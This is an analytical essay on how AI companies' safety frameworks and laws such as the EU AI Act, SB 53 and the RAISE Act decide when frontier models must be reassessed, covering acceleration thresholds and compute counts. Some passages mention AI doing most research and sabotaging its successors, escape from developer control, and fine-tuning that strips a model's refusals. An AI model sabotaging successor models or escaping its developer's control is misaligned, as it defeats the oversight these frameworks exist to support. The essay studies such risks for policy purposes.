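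Stelling and colleagues argue that discretionary language in safety frameworks limits what regulators can verify, and "significantly", "materially" and "unexpectedly" are clear examples. But the old numerical thresholds were harder to check than they looked. Outsiders could count the months between releases, but they could not calculate effective compute without the company's training results. The calendar rule was the easiest for them to enforce, and of the three companies, only Anthropic still has a fixed publishing interval of this kind.

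### Changes that leave the weights alone

A company can make a model more dangerous without retraining it. OpenAI's framework deals with this most directly. It covers any significant change in how the company deploys an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning, releasing the weights or adding major features, if the existing capability or safeguards reports would no longer reasonably apply.

New tools can give a model abilities it lacked. A model that can describe an experiment becomes more useful to an attacker once it can also order materials or control equipment. Google tries to anticipate this by testing models with the software and extra computation that people are likely to use with them. But it typically assesses models for material capability changes after post-training, so adding a tool to a model already in use would not normally prompt an assessment. Anthropic's rule for publishing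 an analysis between Risk Reports applies when it deploys a model, and its framework does not clearly count adding a tool to an existing model as a deployment.

More computation at the time of use has a similar effect. A company may let a model reason longer or make many attempts and keep the best. Raising the limit for customers reveals little new if the original testers used the highest settings, but if they used a lower setting, the old finding may be wrong for the new product. The tests of Claude Opus 4.6 showed that changing only the surrounding software can more than double a model's result on a task.

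Outsiders can also find better ways to use a model after its release, without any update from the developer to signal the change. OpenAI says it monitors new elicitation techniques and reassesses its evaluations as needed. Anthropic's first policy had a more definite rule. If it became apparent that a deployed model could pass the tests for dangerous capabilities after all, the company would stop deploying it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks.

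Fine-tuning access lets customers train their own versions of a model, which can remove its refusals of dangerous requests. Anthropic's May 2025 policy noted that a model might be unable to pass the company's safeguard tests if untrusted users could fine-tune it without moderation, or if the company released its weights. A company can withdraw fine-tuning access, but it cannot recall every copy of released weights. Reassessing a model six months after its weights are released might inform the public or affect the next release, but it could not restore the safeguards. The assessment before a release of weights therefore has to allow for years of improvements that other people make in tools and training.

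### Updates that relied on an earlier model

Anthropic applied its numerical triggers in August 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4.1 less than three months after Claude Opus 4. Its *System Card Addendum* (2025) explained that the update met neither the fourfold nor the six-month condition relative to Opus 4, so the company's policy required no new evaluations. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards and voluntarily ran automated tests to track the model's progress and check its safety assumptions. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Opus 4.1 Is An Incremental Improvement* that this made all the testing optional under the policy.

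Relying on the earlier assessment was reasonable because little time had passed and the stricter safeguards were already in place. A small increase in biological ability would not have changed what Anthropic had to do at that level. An unnoticed jump to the next level would have mattered more, and some of the voluntary tests were meant to rule that out. But another company following the same rule could have skipped those tests.

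In 2026 Anthropic began to compare new models with stronger models it had already assessed. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond Claude Mythos Preview, although Opus 4.8 was somewhat more capable than its predecessor on most cyber tests when run without safeguards. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a review of the release, found it unsurprising that the model had not set off the policy's triggers, since Mythos already existed.

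The size of Claude Opus 5's improvement in July 2026 depended heavily on which model it was compared with. Anthropic reported significant gains over Opus 4.8 on its automated chemical and biological tests, but Opus 5 performed only about as well as Claude Mythos 5, and slightly better on some tests. Anthropic had additional evidence that Mythos 5 was still stronger in this area, and concluded that Opus 5 was also below the threshold for novel weapons.

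Anthropic said that it may omit expensive studies, such as trials of how much a model helps people, for models that do not push the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment. This saves effort for models that might need it more, but it also means that a mistake about a stronger model carries over to a weaker one. Anthropic had called its finding on Mythos 5 much less clear than those for earlier models, and a new model with similar scores is a good opportunity to retest a finding that uncertain.

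Two models with equal abilities can pose different risks if more people can use one of them. Anthropic described Claude Fable 5 as its most capable general-access model, which implies that it restricted access to the stronger Mythos 5. A company that compares a widely available model with a restricted one can reuse the finding about abilities, but it has to judge separately whether the safeguards are good enough for many more users.

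### Frequent light tests or rarer thorough ones

Anthropic lengthened its calendar interval for new assessments from three months to six after finishing a round of tests three days late. It said the delay had allowed better elicitation and better evaluations, and that the longer interval would avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". The three-month schedule had also forced teams to prioritize frequent tests over more comprehensive ones and better methods.

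Some evidence supports this explanation. In the same review, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Such tests can miss an ability no matter how often a company runs them. But Anthropic was relaxing a rule it had just broken, and a three-day delay is weak evidence that it needed three more months. It could have kept the shorter interval for light tests and doubled only the interval for thorough ones.

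Repeating a light test adds little assurance if every round has the same flaw. Suppose the test misses a dangerous model 30% of the time. If the errors were independent, four rounds would all miss it less than 1% of the time (0.3⁴). But if the test misses the model because testers haven't given the model the right tools, all four rounds will probably fail for the same reason, and the chance of missing it stays near 30%. A thorough assessment is more likely to find this flaw because staff have time to try other tools and examine why the model failed.

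Light tests also tend to saturate as models approach a threshold, when the company most needs an answer. This is a reason to shorten the interval between thorough assessments as models get closer. Anthropic's first policy suggested that higher levels of risk might warrant testing after every doubling of effective compute. A later version let the Responsible Scaling Officer limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase if a model was just below a threshold.

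A company could run light tests on every release and require a thorough assessment whenever too much has changed, or too much time has passed, since the last thorough one. The light tests could trigger that assessment early, but passing them would never postpone it or reset the point from which change is measured. The company would still need judgement to measure the change, because no single number currently captures the combined effect of better training, tools and reasoning. But a published time limit would at least prevent a series of apparently minor updates from delaying a thorough assessment indefinitely.

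## Thresholds on the speed of AI progress

An incremental trigger depends on how much a model's capabilities have changed from a reference point, and thresholds for automated AI research also depend on how fast they changed. Developers worry that AI could take over so much AI development that each generation arrives sooner than the last, leaving people less time to test models and build safeguards. Anthropic warns that this could make all the other threats in its policy develop very quickly.

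Acceleration is a change in the pace of progress across a series of models, so demonstrating it requires measuring that pace before and after, which no single task can do. A model might make a piece of code run 400 times faster, but the project that needs the code may still wait weeks for an experiment to finish. Developers therefore define these thresholds partly by what a model can do and partly by a trend. Testing a model's abilities can give warning before progress speeds up. A trend is more direct evidence of acceleration, but it takes months to observe, and by then the faster progress has already happened.

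### The written definitions

| Developer and level | Ability that meets it | Change of pace that meets it | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Having the same impact as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | None | Security controls at the High standard |
| OpenAI, Critical | Being a superhuman research-scientist agent | A generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards |
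| Google DeepMind, acceleration level 1 | None | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates | Security level 3 |
| Google DeepMind, automation level 1 | Fully automating the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable total cost | None | Security level 4, across the whole field |
| Anthropic, automated R&D | Replacing all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost | A doubled rate of progress, plausibly because of AI | Ambitious security research, monitoring of all critical AI development, and outside review of Risk Reports |

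OpenAI treats its High level as a sign that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate. It wants to have made significant progress on safety research, operations and security by then, because the Critical level will demand much more. It defines Critical as recursive self-improvement, or "fully automated AI R&D", indicated by either a superhuman research agent (the leading indicator) or a faster pace of AI progress (the lagging indicator).

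OpenAI's example of a generational improvement is the step from its o1 model to o3, completed in four weeks. This implies that the same step would take about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. If "several months" means three, a company would have to make about three such improvements in a row, each in four weeks, before the lagging indicator applied.

A model reaches Google's acceleration level only if it has already "been used to accelerate AI development". A model that could speed up research but has not been used that way would not qualify. Google expects acceleration to come from systems of models built into researchers' workflows, so a thief who stole only the weights would gain less. Google gives this as a reason against costlier security at this level.

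Google can continue developing a model that reaches either of its levels as long as the weights are adequately secured. It requires a safety case, meaning an argument that others can assess for why the risk is acceptable, before it releases the model or uses it internally for high-risk work such as automating AI research.

Anthropic's first route requires a model that could replace the company's entire research staff. This is much more demanding than its older threshold of automating an entry-level researcher's job, which Anthropic had already found difficult to rule out for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic counts costs within a factor of five as competitive, so a model could still qualify if it cost more than the people it replaced.

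The second route has several conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions.
- The rate is also double the fastest that Anthropic observed over at least three model generations before AI contributed significantly.
- It is plausible that automation of research or engineering caused much of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computation or a general rise in productivity.
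- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Anthropic does not have to wait for a full year of results, because it only has to "expect" a doubling. The threshold in principle also covers fields such as energy, robotics and weapons development, but for now the company tests only AI research, which it finds easier to assess.

### From ninefold to 81-fold

Anthropic explains a doubled rate as two years of normal progress in one year. In its example of a normal year, developers use 3 times as much computation and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, which together have the effect of 9 times as much computation. Two normal years would have the effect of 81 times as much (9 × 9), and a company progressing at double the rate would achieve this in one year.

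Progress of this kind multiplies, so a year of 18-fold progress is only about 1.3 times as fast as a normal, ninefold year, not twice as fast.

The same example shows why faster researchers may not be enough. Suppose AI doubles the rate at which algorithms improve, while computation still grows threefold. Algorithms then become 9 times as efficient in a year, and the total scale-up is 27-fold, or 1.5 times the normal rate. To reach 81-fold with the same threefold growth in computation, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of improvement in one.

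Doubling researchers' productivity may not be enough to double even the rate of algorithmic improvement. Anthropic warns that doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double progress. Researchers might come up with ideas twice as fast but still have to wait for the same computers to test them. The median estimate among Anthropic's staff was that Opus 4.6 had doubled their productivity, but the company's overall pace could have changed much less.

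### When AI keeps progress steady

In July 2026 Anthropic settled an ambiguity in the second route. Suppose a company's models normally gain 14 points a year on some index, but the easy improvements run out and the gain would fall to 7 points without AI. AI makes up the difference, so the models still gain 14.

In the April 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic compared progress only with the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions. This company would have met the numerical condition, since its pace of 14 points a year is double the expected 7. It would not meet the July version's condition, which also requires double the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, or 28 points a year in this case. The July version partly restores a comparison from February, when Anthropic's working test was whether a model could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024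 rate into one.

Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. If AI is only offsetting a slowdown from other causes, there could be a strong argument that the trend will continue. OpenAI's stated worry, that new risks will emerge faster than its oversight can handle, also supports using the historical rate, because staff have as much time between generations as before if the pace has not changed. Anthropic can also look up the historical rate, but it would have to guess what the rate would be without AI.

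The opposite view is that AI's contribution matters even when it is hidden, because the slowdown that hides it cannot last forever. In the following example, the gain people could make without AI shrinks each year, while the gain AI adds doubles each year from the second year on.

| Year | Gain without AI | Gain added by AI | Total gain | Total compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 0 | 14 | 1.0 times |
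| 2 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1.4 times |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 14 | 2.3 times |
| 4 | 3 | 16 | 19 | 6.3 times |
| 5 | 1 | 32 | 33 | 33 times |

This company would meet the April version's numerical condition in the third year. It would not observe the doubling that the July version requires until the fifth year, when AI was already doing nearly everything. It could act earlier if it forecast the doubling, but three years of steady results would make that forecast hard to defend inside the company.

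Theft is another concern. Google recommends stronger security for models at its acceleration level because access to one could help a hostile group build more powerful models. A model that supplied more than half of a leading company's progress would be equally valuable to a thief even if the company's overall pace had not changed.

A steady pace also does not show that people still control the research. If AI does most of the work on its successors, it has many chances to sabotage them. Anthropic covers this danger separately, in its threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings.

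The clarification makes sense for a threshold meant to mark runaway acceleration, but it leaves smaller accelerations without a threshold. Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier or more measurable thresholds with less demanding safeguards. AI's share of a company's progress would be a natural basis for one, though the company could only estimate it roughly.

### One formula for three companies

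Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose minimum thresholds that would apply to every company and that outsiders could check. For cyberattacks, a model would need stronger safeguards once it could complete a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. They could not set a minimum for biology because no existing unsaturated, widely validated test covers the whole process. They consider AI research the area where companies could adopt a common threshold now.

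Since nobody has seen automated AI research cause harm, they do not try to estimate the harm. They propose a threshold for a model that makes AI progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. The rate of improvement between two models is:

**rₙ = (Cₙ − Cₙ₋₁) / (tₙ − tₙ₋₁)**

- Cₙ is the capability score of a company's latest frontier model, meaning one that scores higher than every model the company released before it.
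- Cₙ₋₁ is the score of the company's previous frontier model.
- tₙ and tₙ₋₁ are the two release dates.
- rₙ is the rate of improvement, for example in points per year.

The baseline rate, r₀, is the slope of a line fitted to the company's earlier scores. A model crosses the threshold if it meets both of these conditions:

**rₙ / r₀ ≥ 5 and tₙ − tₙ₋₁ ≥ 3 months**

A company that released a better model every month would never meet the second condition, however fast it progressed. The paper therefore gives a version that looks back over k releases instead of one:

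**rₙ,ₖ = (Cₙ − Cₙ₋ₖ) / (tₙ − tₙ₋ₖ)**

The conditions are the same, with rₙ,ₖ in place of rₙ and tₙ₋ₖ in place of tₙ₋₁. Suppose a company's monthly releases score 150, 156, 162 and 168, and its baseline is 14 points a year. Comparing the last model with the first (k = 3) gives 18 points in three months, or 72 points a year. That is 5.1 times the baseline, so the last model crosses the threshold. If progress is getting steadily faster, the company only needs to check the shortest period of at least three months, because that will have the highest rate.

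As with the baselines for risk, the baseline period must stay fixed, because a moving one could hide a large total acceleration. Anterola and colleagues suggest either 2018–2024 or 2024 alone.

Release dates are a weaker part of the proposal because delaying a release makes progress look slower. A gain of 20 points in three months is 5.7 times a baseline of 14 points a year. If the company waits two more months to release the model, the same gain appears to have taken five months, and the ratio falls to 3.4. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to use the date when a model became available inside the company, and suggest that outside audits may be necessary if companies delay releases to stay below the threshold.

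### Five times for three months, or twice for a year

The figures of five times and three months come from comparing OpenAI's threshold with Anthropic's. Anterola and colleagues interpret OpenAI's "several months" as three, and apply Anthropic's doubled rate over a year. Both then produce the same amount of progress beyond the trend:

- Anthropic: (2r₀ − r₀) × 1 year = r₀
- OpenAI: (5r₀ − r₀) × ¼ year = r₀

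With a baseline of 14 points a year, doubling the rate for a year adds 14 extra points. Five times the rate for three months also adds 14, because it brings 17.5 points instead of 3.5. The result also holds if capability grows exponentially, as long as the rate in 2024 was the same as the average for 2018–2024. The paper treats Google's threshold as compatible because Google does not quantify "substantially accelerating".

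However, the two rules are equivalent only in how much progress they have allowed at one moment. A company that doubled its pace for three years would gain 42 points beyond the trend and could meet Anthropic's numerical conditions in the first year. But its ratio would remain at 2, so it would never cross the proposed threshold. Anterola and colleagues intend the threshold as a minimum that any company could tighten, but a minimum that ignores a permanent doubling is very low. They also used a version of Anthropic's policy from before the July change.

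A forum post, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, makes a related objection to OpenAI's lagging indicator. It argues that about three years of progress could accumulate before the indicator applies. That would take about seven months at five times the 2024 rate. If "several months" means three, 15 months of progress would accumulate, which is less alarming but still a lot for a rule that is supposed to halt development. The post also points out that OpenAI has not given a measurable definition of a generational improvement.

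### Applying the formula to recent models

Anterola and colleagues mainly recommend the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale. The index can keep measuring progress as long as some of its benchmarks remain difficult, and Epoch can add new ones. Even an index that misses important abilities may give a fair estimate of how fast models are improving.

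They tested the formula on Claude Mythos Preview, using Anthropic's version of the index, which has different benchmarks. Mythos scored 161 in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 152 only 61 days earlier, so they compared Mythos with Claude Opus 4.5 instead, which had scored 145 in November 2025. The gain was 16 points in 134 days, or about 44 points a year. The baseline rate, calculated from two earlier Claude models, was about 16 points a year.

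The ratio was therefore about 2.7, well below 5. Mythos would have needed to gain about 30 points to cross the threshold. Ignoring the three-month rule and comparing Mythos with Opus 4.6 would have given a ratio of 3.3.

A ratio of 2.7 is above the doubling in Anthropic's policy, but it does not show that Mythos crossed Anthropic's threshold. The ratio covers less than five months and depends on scores that Anterola and colleagues could read only approximately. It also does not show whether AI caused the faster progress.

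More recent scores on Epoch's public index show how easily someone could misapply the formula. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026), scored 169. *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* reported that Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, had set a new record of 174.

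Five points in 67 days is about 27 points a year, nearly twice the baseline. This comparison meets none of the formula's requirements, so it does not show the doubling described in Anthropic's policy or progress towards the fivefold threshold.

| Requirement | From GPT-6 Astra to Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|
| Two models from the same company | One from OpenAI and one from Anthropic |
| At least three months between releases | 67 days |
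| At least 5 times the baseline rate | About 1.9 times |

The models have to come from the same company because the threshold concerns how fast a company's AI is improving its successors. Anthropic did not build Fable 5.2 by improving Astra. The five-point gap between the two models depends partly on when each company released its model.

The minimum window matters because small scoring errors distort the yearly rate more over short periods. If each score could be wrong by one point up or down, the real gain would be between 3 and 7 points, and the yearly rate between 16 and 38 points. Over a full three months, a company with this baseline would have to gain 17.5 points to reach the fivefold rate, and a gain that large is much harder to attribute to measurement error.

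Epoch's baseline also covers a later period than the one Anterola and colleagues recommend. If AI was already speeding up research in 2025 and 2026, a baseline of 14 points a year is too high and makes any new acceleration look smaller than it is.

### What developers and evaluators found in 2026

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, most of which involved software.

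Anterola and colleagues would use the logarithm of a measure that grows exponentially, so the ratio of two rates depends on their doubling times. A measure that doubles every 3.6 months would be growing at twice the baseline rate if the baseline doubling time were 7.2 months, and at five times the baseline rate if it were 18 months. The group decided against using time horizons as its main measure because by May 2026 the existing test had few tasks left that the best models could not do. METR's harder tasks partly address that concern.

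The forum post on OpenAI's threshold proposes that companies halt when an independent body finds that a model's time horizon has passed two months. If that means about 330 working hours, a model with a 27-hour horizon is about 3.6 doublings away and, at METR's latest pace, would reach the threshold in about 13 months. This rule would be easier to check than OpenAI's, but it would respond to a level of ability rather than to acceleration.

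OpenAI measured how well its agents do the company's own research. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the agents completed, without help, 46% of assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

Agents can succeed at twice as many tasks without doubling the speed of research. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and may have learned which ones the agents do well. The tasks are also only part of the work. Suppose they take half of a project's time, and waiting for experiments takes the other half. If agents instantly completed 46% of the tasks and nobody had to check the results, the project would finish 1.3 times as fast. Even if the agents instantly completed every task, it would finish only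 twice as fast. A fivefold speedup would require cutting 80% of the total time, including most of the waiting.

The results for GPT-6 Astra suggest that OpenAI's models had not clearly reached even the High level by September. In one test, models have to resolve 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 78.05% (equivalent to 32 of the 41), which was higher than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol but below OpenAI's indicative threshold for High. Astra also sped up the training of a small language model more than Sol did, but OpenAI cautioned that this does not show that Astra can design and run training at the largest scale.

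OpenAI also said in September that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern". That claim is consistent with the debugging result, because an intern is less capable than the mid-career engineer in the definition of High. But OpenAI has to judge when its agents have moved from one level to the other, and their success rate doubled in the seven months to October.

Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. This implies that Google had not reached its acceleration level, which requires substantially faster progress than before.

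In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. He may have been describing a change since October, or using the term loosely for any AI help with building new models. His account and the October finding could also both be correct if AI was doing more of the work while the overall pace stayed the same. The October finding is better evidence about the threshold because it came with measurements. If the pace has since changed, Google would have to reassess its acceleration level.

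Anthropic concluded in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its older threshold. A model that cannot replace an entry-level researcher cannot replace the whole research staff either, so Opus 4.6 was also below the first route of the current threshold. This is only weak evidence that Anthropic's later models are below the threshold, or that the company has not crossed it by the second route, which depends on its overall pace of progress.

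### Finding the cause

Even if progress clearly accelerated, the cause would still be uncertain. In Anthropic's example, a company might achieve an 81-fold scale-up because computation and algorithmic efficiency each grew 9-fold instead of 3-fold. Half of the acceleration would come from buying more computers, and the other half might come from AI, hiring more researchers or one unusually good idea.

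Anthropic sets a fairly low standard of proof for the cause of the doubling, since it need only be "plausible" that automation caused a substantial part of it. The standard for future acceleration is higher, because continued progress must now seem "likely" to bring even greater acceleration, whereas in April it was enough that it "could". A company could therefore accept AI as a plausible cause and still conclude that it had not crossed the threshold, by arguing that the acceleration would soon level off.

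Google had to make this kind of judgement about its Gemini 4 Argon model, which scored above the trend. It attributed the score to more computation and organisational investment. That may well be right, but an outsider would need Google's records of computation and staffing to check.

Anterola and colleagues suggest two ways to check what caused a jump in progress. One is to see whether models are also improving much faster on benchmarks of AI research itself. The other is to look for a sudden change in inputs, such as the computation used for training and experiments. If computation jumped at the same time as progress, it is a likely explanation. Neither check is conclusive, because a company can increase computation and automate research in the same months.

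They also argue that rapid progress may justify safeguards whatever its cause, because the risks from weapons and cyberattacks would grow faster too. This is persuasive for safeguards that depend on time, such as more frequent testing. A safety team with one month between models instead of five has less time to test each one, whether the company bought more computers or automated its researchers.

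The cause of an acceleration matters more for predicting whether it will continue. Acceleration from spending should slow when a company can no longer increase its spending, while acceleration from AI could lead to further acceleration. A policy could reasonably require faster testing and stronger security as soon as the rate of progress doubles, and use evidence about the cause to decide whether to halt development.

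Any measured rate of progress also lags, because a company builds its latest model before that model can help with research. The rate therefore reflects only the help of earlier models. If AI is driving the acceleration, progress will probably be faster in the next interval than in the one just measured.

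## Accumulated training compute and other triggers in law

Company policies have mostly stopped using effective compute to decide when to reassess a model, but laws still use a simpler measure, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, with no adjustment for better algorithms. They impose duties once that total passes a fixed threshold. The total grows as training continues, so a series of small additions can take a model past the threshold.

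| Law | Operations used in training | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ | Duties began on 2 August 2025 and enforcement, including fines, on 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when duties began have until 2 August 2027 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | Took effect on 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ | Signed, but takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

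EU law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The law classes a model with these capabilities as posing systemic risk. Its provider, usually the company that developed it, must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

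The provider of a model above the compute threshold can argue that the model is an exception. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The provider cannot seek an exemption on the grounds that safeguards make the model safe. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

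California's figure is ten times higher and is part of the definition of a frontier model. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's summary of SB 53, explains that the total includes compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications.

### Crossing the line after release

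For many language models, the Commission accepts 6 × P × D as a rough estimate of the number of training operations, where P is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) used in training. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 14 trillion tokens would need about 8.4 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the EU threshold.

| Stage | Operations added (× 10²⁴) | Running total (× 10²⁴) |
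|---|---|---|
| Large initial training run | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| Generating private training data with AI | 0.5 | 8.9 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning before release | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| First update after release | 0.4 | 9.9 |
| Second update after release | 0.4 | 10.3 |

The second update adds only 4% to the total, but it takes the model over the 10²⁵ threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed the threshold, and it could learn this before the update's training begins. The model's total would still be only about a tenth of California's threshold.

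The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after its large initial training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, but a new initial run starts a new compute count. A company could therefore train ten separate models with 9 × 10²⁴ operations each without any of them exceeding the threshold.

The Commission also allows estimates to be off by up to 30%, so a company that reports 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations might have used almost 1.3 × 10²⁵. In November 2026, civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament asked the EU in an open letter to build the capacity to check such claims (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

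### When another company does the training

The Commission uses a different rule when one company modifies another's model. The modifier becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion for such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk.

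A company that passes this mark when modifying a systemic-risk model takes on the systemic-risk duties for the modified version. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional, and most fine-tuning uses far less computation.

The same training can therefore have different legal results depending on who does it. Suppose a model took 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and further training adds 2 × 10²⁴. If the original provider does this work, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵ and the provider must notify the Commission. If another company does it, the modification uses 22% of the original computation, so that company would not normally become a provider. Nobody would then have to treat the modified model as posing systemic risk unless the Commission stepped in, even though it could be identical to the model the original provider would have produced.

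The guidelines do not specify whether to add several small modifications together. If a company modifies a model three times, using 15% of the original computation each time, no modification reaches a third alone, but together they use 45%. The guidelines refer to the computation used for "the modification", which suggests counting each one separately. But the one-third figure is only an indication of significant change, and three small modifications can change a model as much as one large one. Adding them together would fit the purpose of the rule better, and the Commission could say so when it next revises the guidelines. The guidelines are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice would make the final decision.

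SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed, would have set a separate threshold for modified models. According to a California State Assembly analysis, one version would have covered a model made by using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations to fine-tune a model that was already covered. SB 53 instead adds the compute used in later training to the original total.

### The EU's Code of Practice

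The EU uses training compute to determine which models it presumes to pose systemic risk, but the rules for those models depend mainly on capabilities. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted by independent experts, gives providers one way to meet their duties. It is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must show that it complies by other adequate means.

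Companies that sign must write a safety framework with risk tiers, which closely resemble capability thresholds. The tiers must be measurable and defined by what a model can do, but companies may add other factors, such as estimates of risk. At least one tier for each risk must be above the model's current level. Companies must also estimate when one of their models will exceed the highest tier they have already reached.

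A company may proceed with development, release or use only if it finds the risk acceptable after allowing a safety margin. The margin must account for later improvements in the model, weak elicitation and safeguards that might fail. The margin resembles Google's safety buffer but covers more sources of error.

The Code requires companies to run lighter evaluations between full assessments, at trigger points they choose and justify in advance. They can base these on time, training compute, stage of development, the number or type of users, inference compute, or new tools. The Code gives no figures, so one company could test after every doubling of compute and another every three months.

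Before releasing a model, a company must send the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a Model Report explaining why the risk is acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that explanation. It must update the report if it has reason to believe that something has materially undermined the explanation. The Code gives several examples:

- Further training, additional tools or more computation at use has materially changed the model's abilities.
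- People are using the model in materially different ways.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- Better testing methods suggest that the earlier assessment was materially wrong.

If the company made the change deliberately, it must finish a full assessment and update the report before releasing the change. This partly fills a gap in some company policies, which do not clearly require an assessment when the company adds a tool to an existing model. The company still has to decide whether a change is material.

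The Code also requires a company to update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, unless a model's abilities have not changed, a more capable model will replace it within a month, or the model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

Under the Code, a company need not follow the security commitment for a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. As with marginal risk, this baseline rises whenever another company releases the weights of a more capable model.

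### What developers must publish in the United States

SB 53 lets developers set their own capability thresholds. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a framework explaining how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how they decide when they have modified a model substantially enough to require a new public report. A developer must therefore have an incremental trigger, but it can choose how much change activates it.

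The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk must also involve at least one of three kinds of conduct: expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape from the control of the model's developer or user. All the harm must come from a single incident, so a thousand small thefts by a model would not count, whatever their total cost.

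New York's RAISE Act will require similar disclosures, including a framework that, as in California, explains the developer's approach to thresholds for catastrophic risk, according to the law firm Davis Polk. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that the original act covered models that passed 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in computation. On 27 March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments that adopted California's definition of a covered model and, like California's law, used revenue to identify large developers.

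### Why lawmakers count computation

A developer has to reserve computing power before a large training run, so it can estimate total training compute before there is a model whose capabilities can be tested. This measure also combines the model's size with the amount of training data, and a regulator can apply it without first agreeing with companies on what makes a model dangerous.

The main weakness of a compute threshold, which the Frontier Model Forum identified, is that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given ability. If a new method halves that computation, a model that would have taken 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train takes 8 × 10²⁴ and falls below the EU threshold. The Commission does not count even a large amount of computation if it was used in research that leads to a better method.

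Distillation creates a larger gap. Suppose a company spends 2 × 10²⁶ operations on training a large model, then 5 × 10²⁴ on generating answers with it and training a smaller model to imitate them. Under the guidelines, the computation used to train the large model does not count towards the smaller model's total. The smaller model is therefore at half the EU threshold, although it learned from a model at 20 times the threshold.

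Neither threshold includes the computation used after release. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared legal regimes that rely on training computation and found that none imposed a duty based on the computation used to run a model. The EU Code treats an increase in that computation as a possible reason to reassess a model, but only for models that the systemic-risk rules already cover.

A fixed compute threshold can also cover too many models. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's Safety & Security Chapter said they had assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it, in a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. They warned that hundreds of models could pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years, many of them well behind the most advanced.

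### Changing the figures

The Commission can change the EU threshold, or add benchmarks and other indicators, through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers granted by the AI Act. Raising the threshold would exclude many harmless models, but the compute count already misses some efficient models and would then miss more. Adding a capability test at the same time could reduce that problem.

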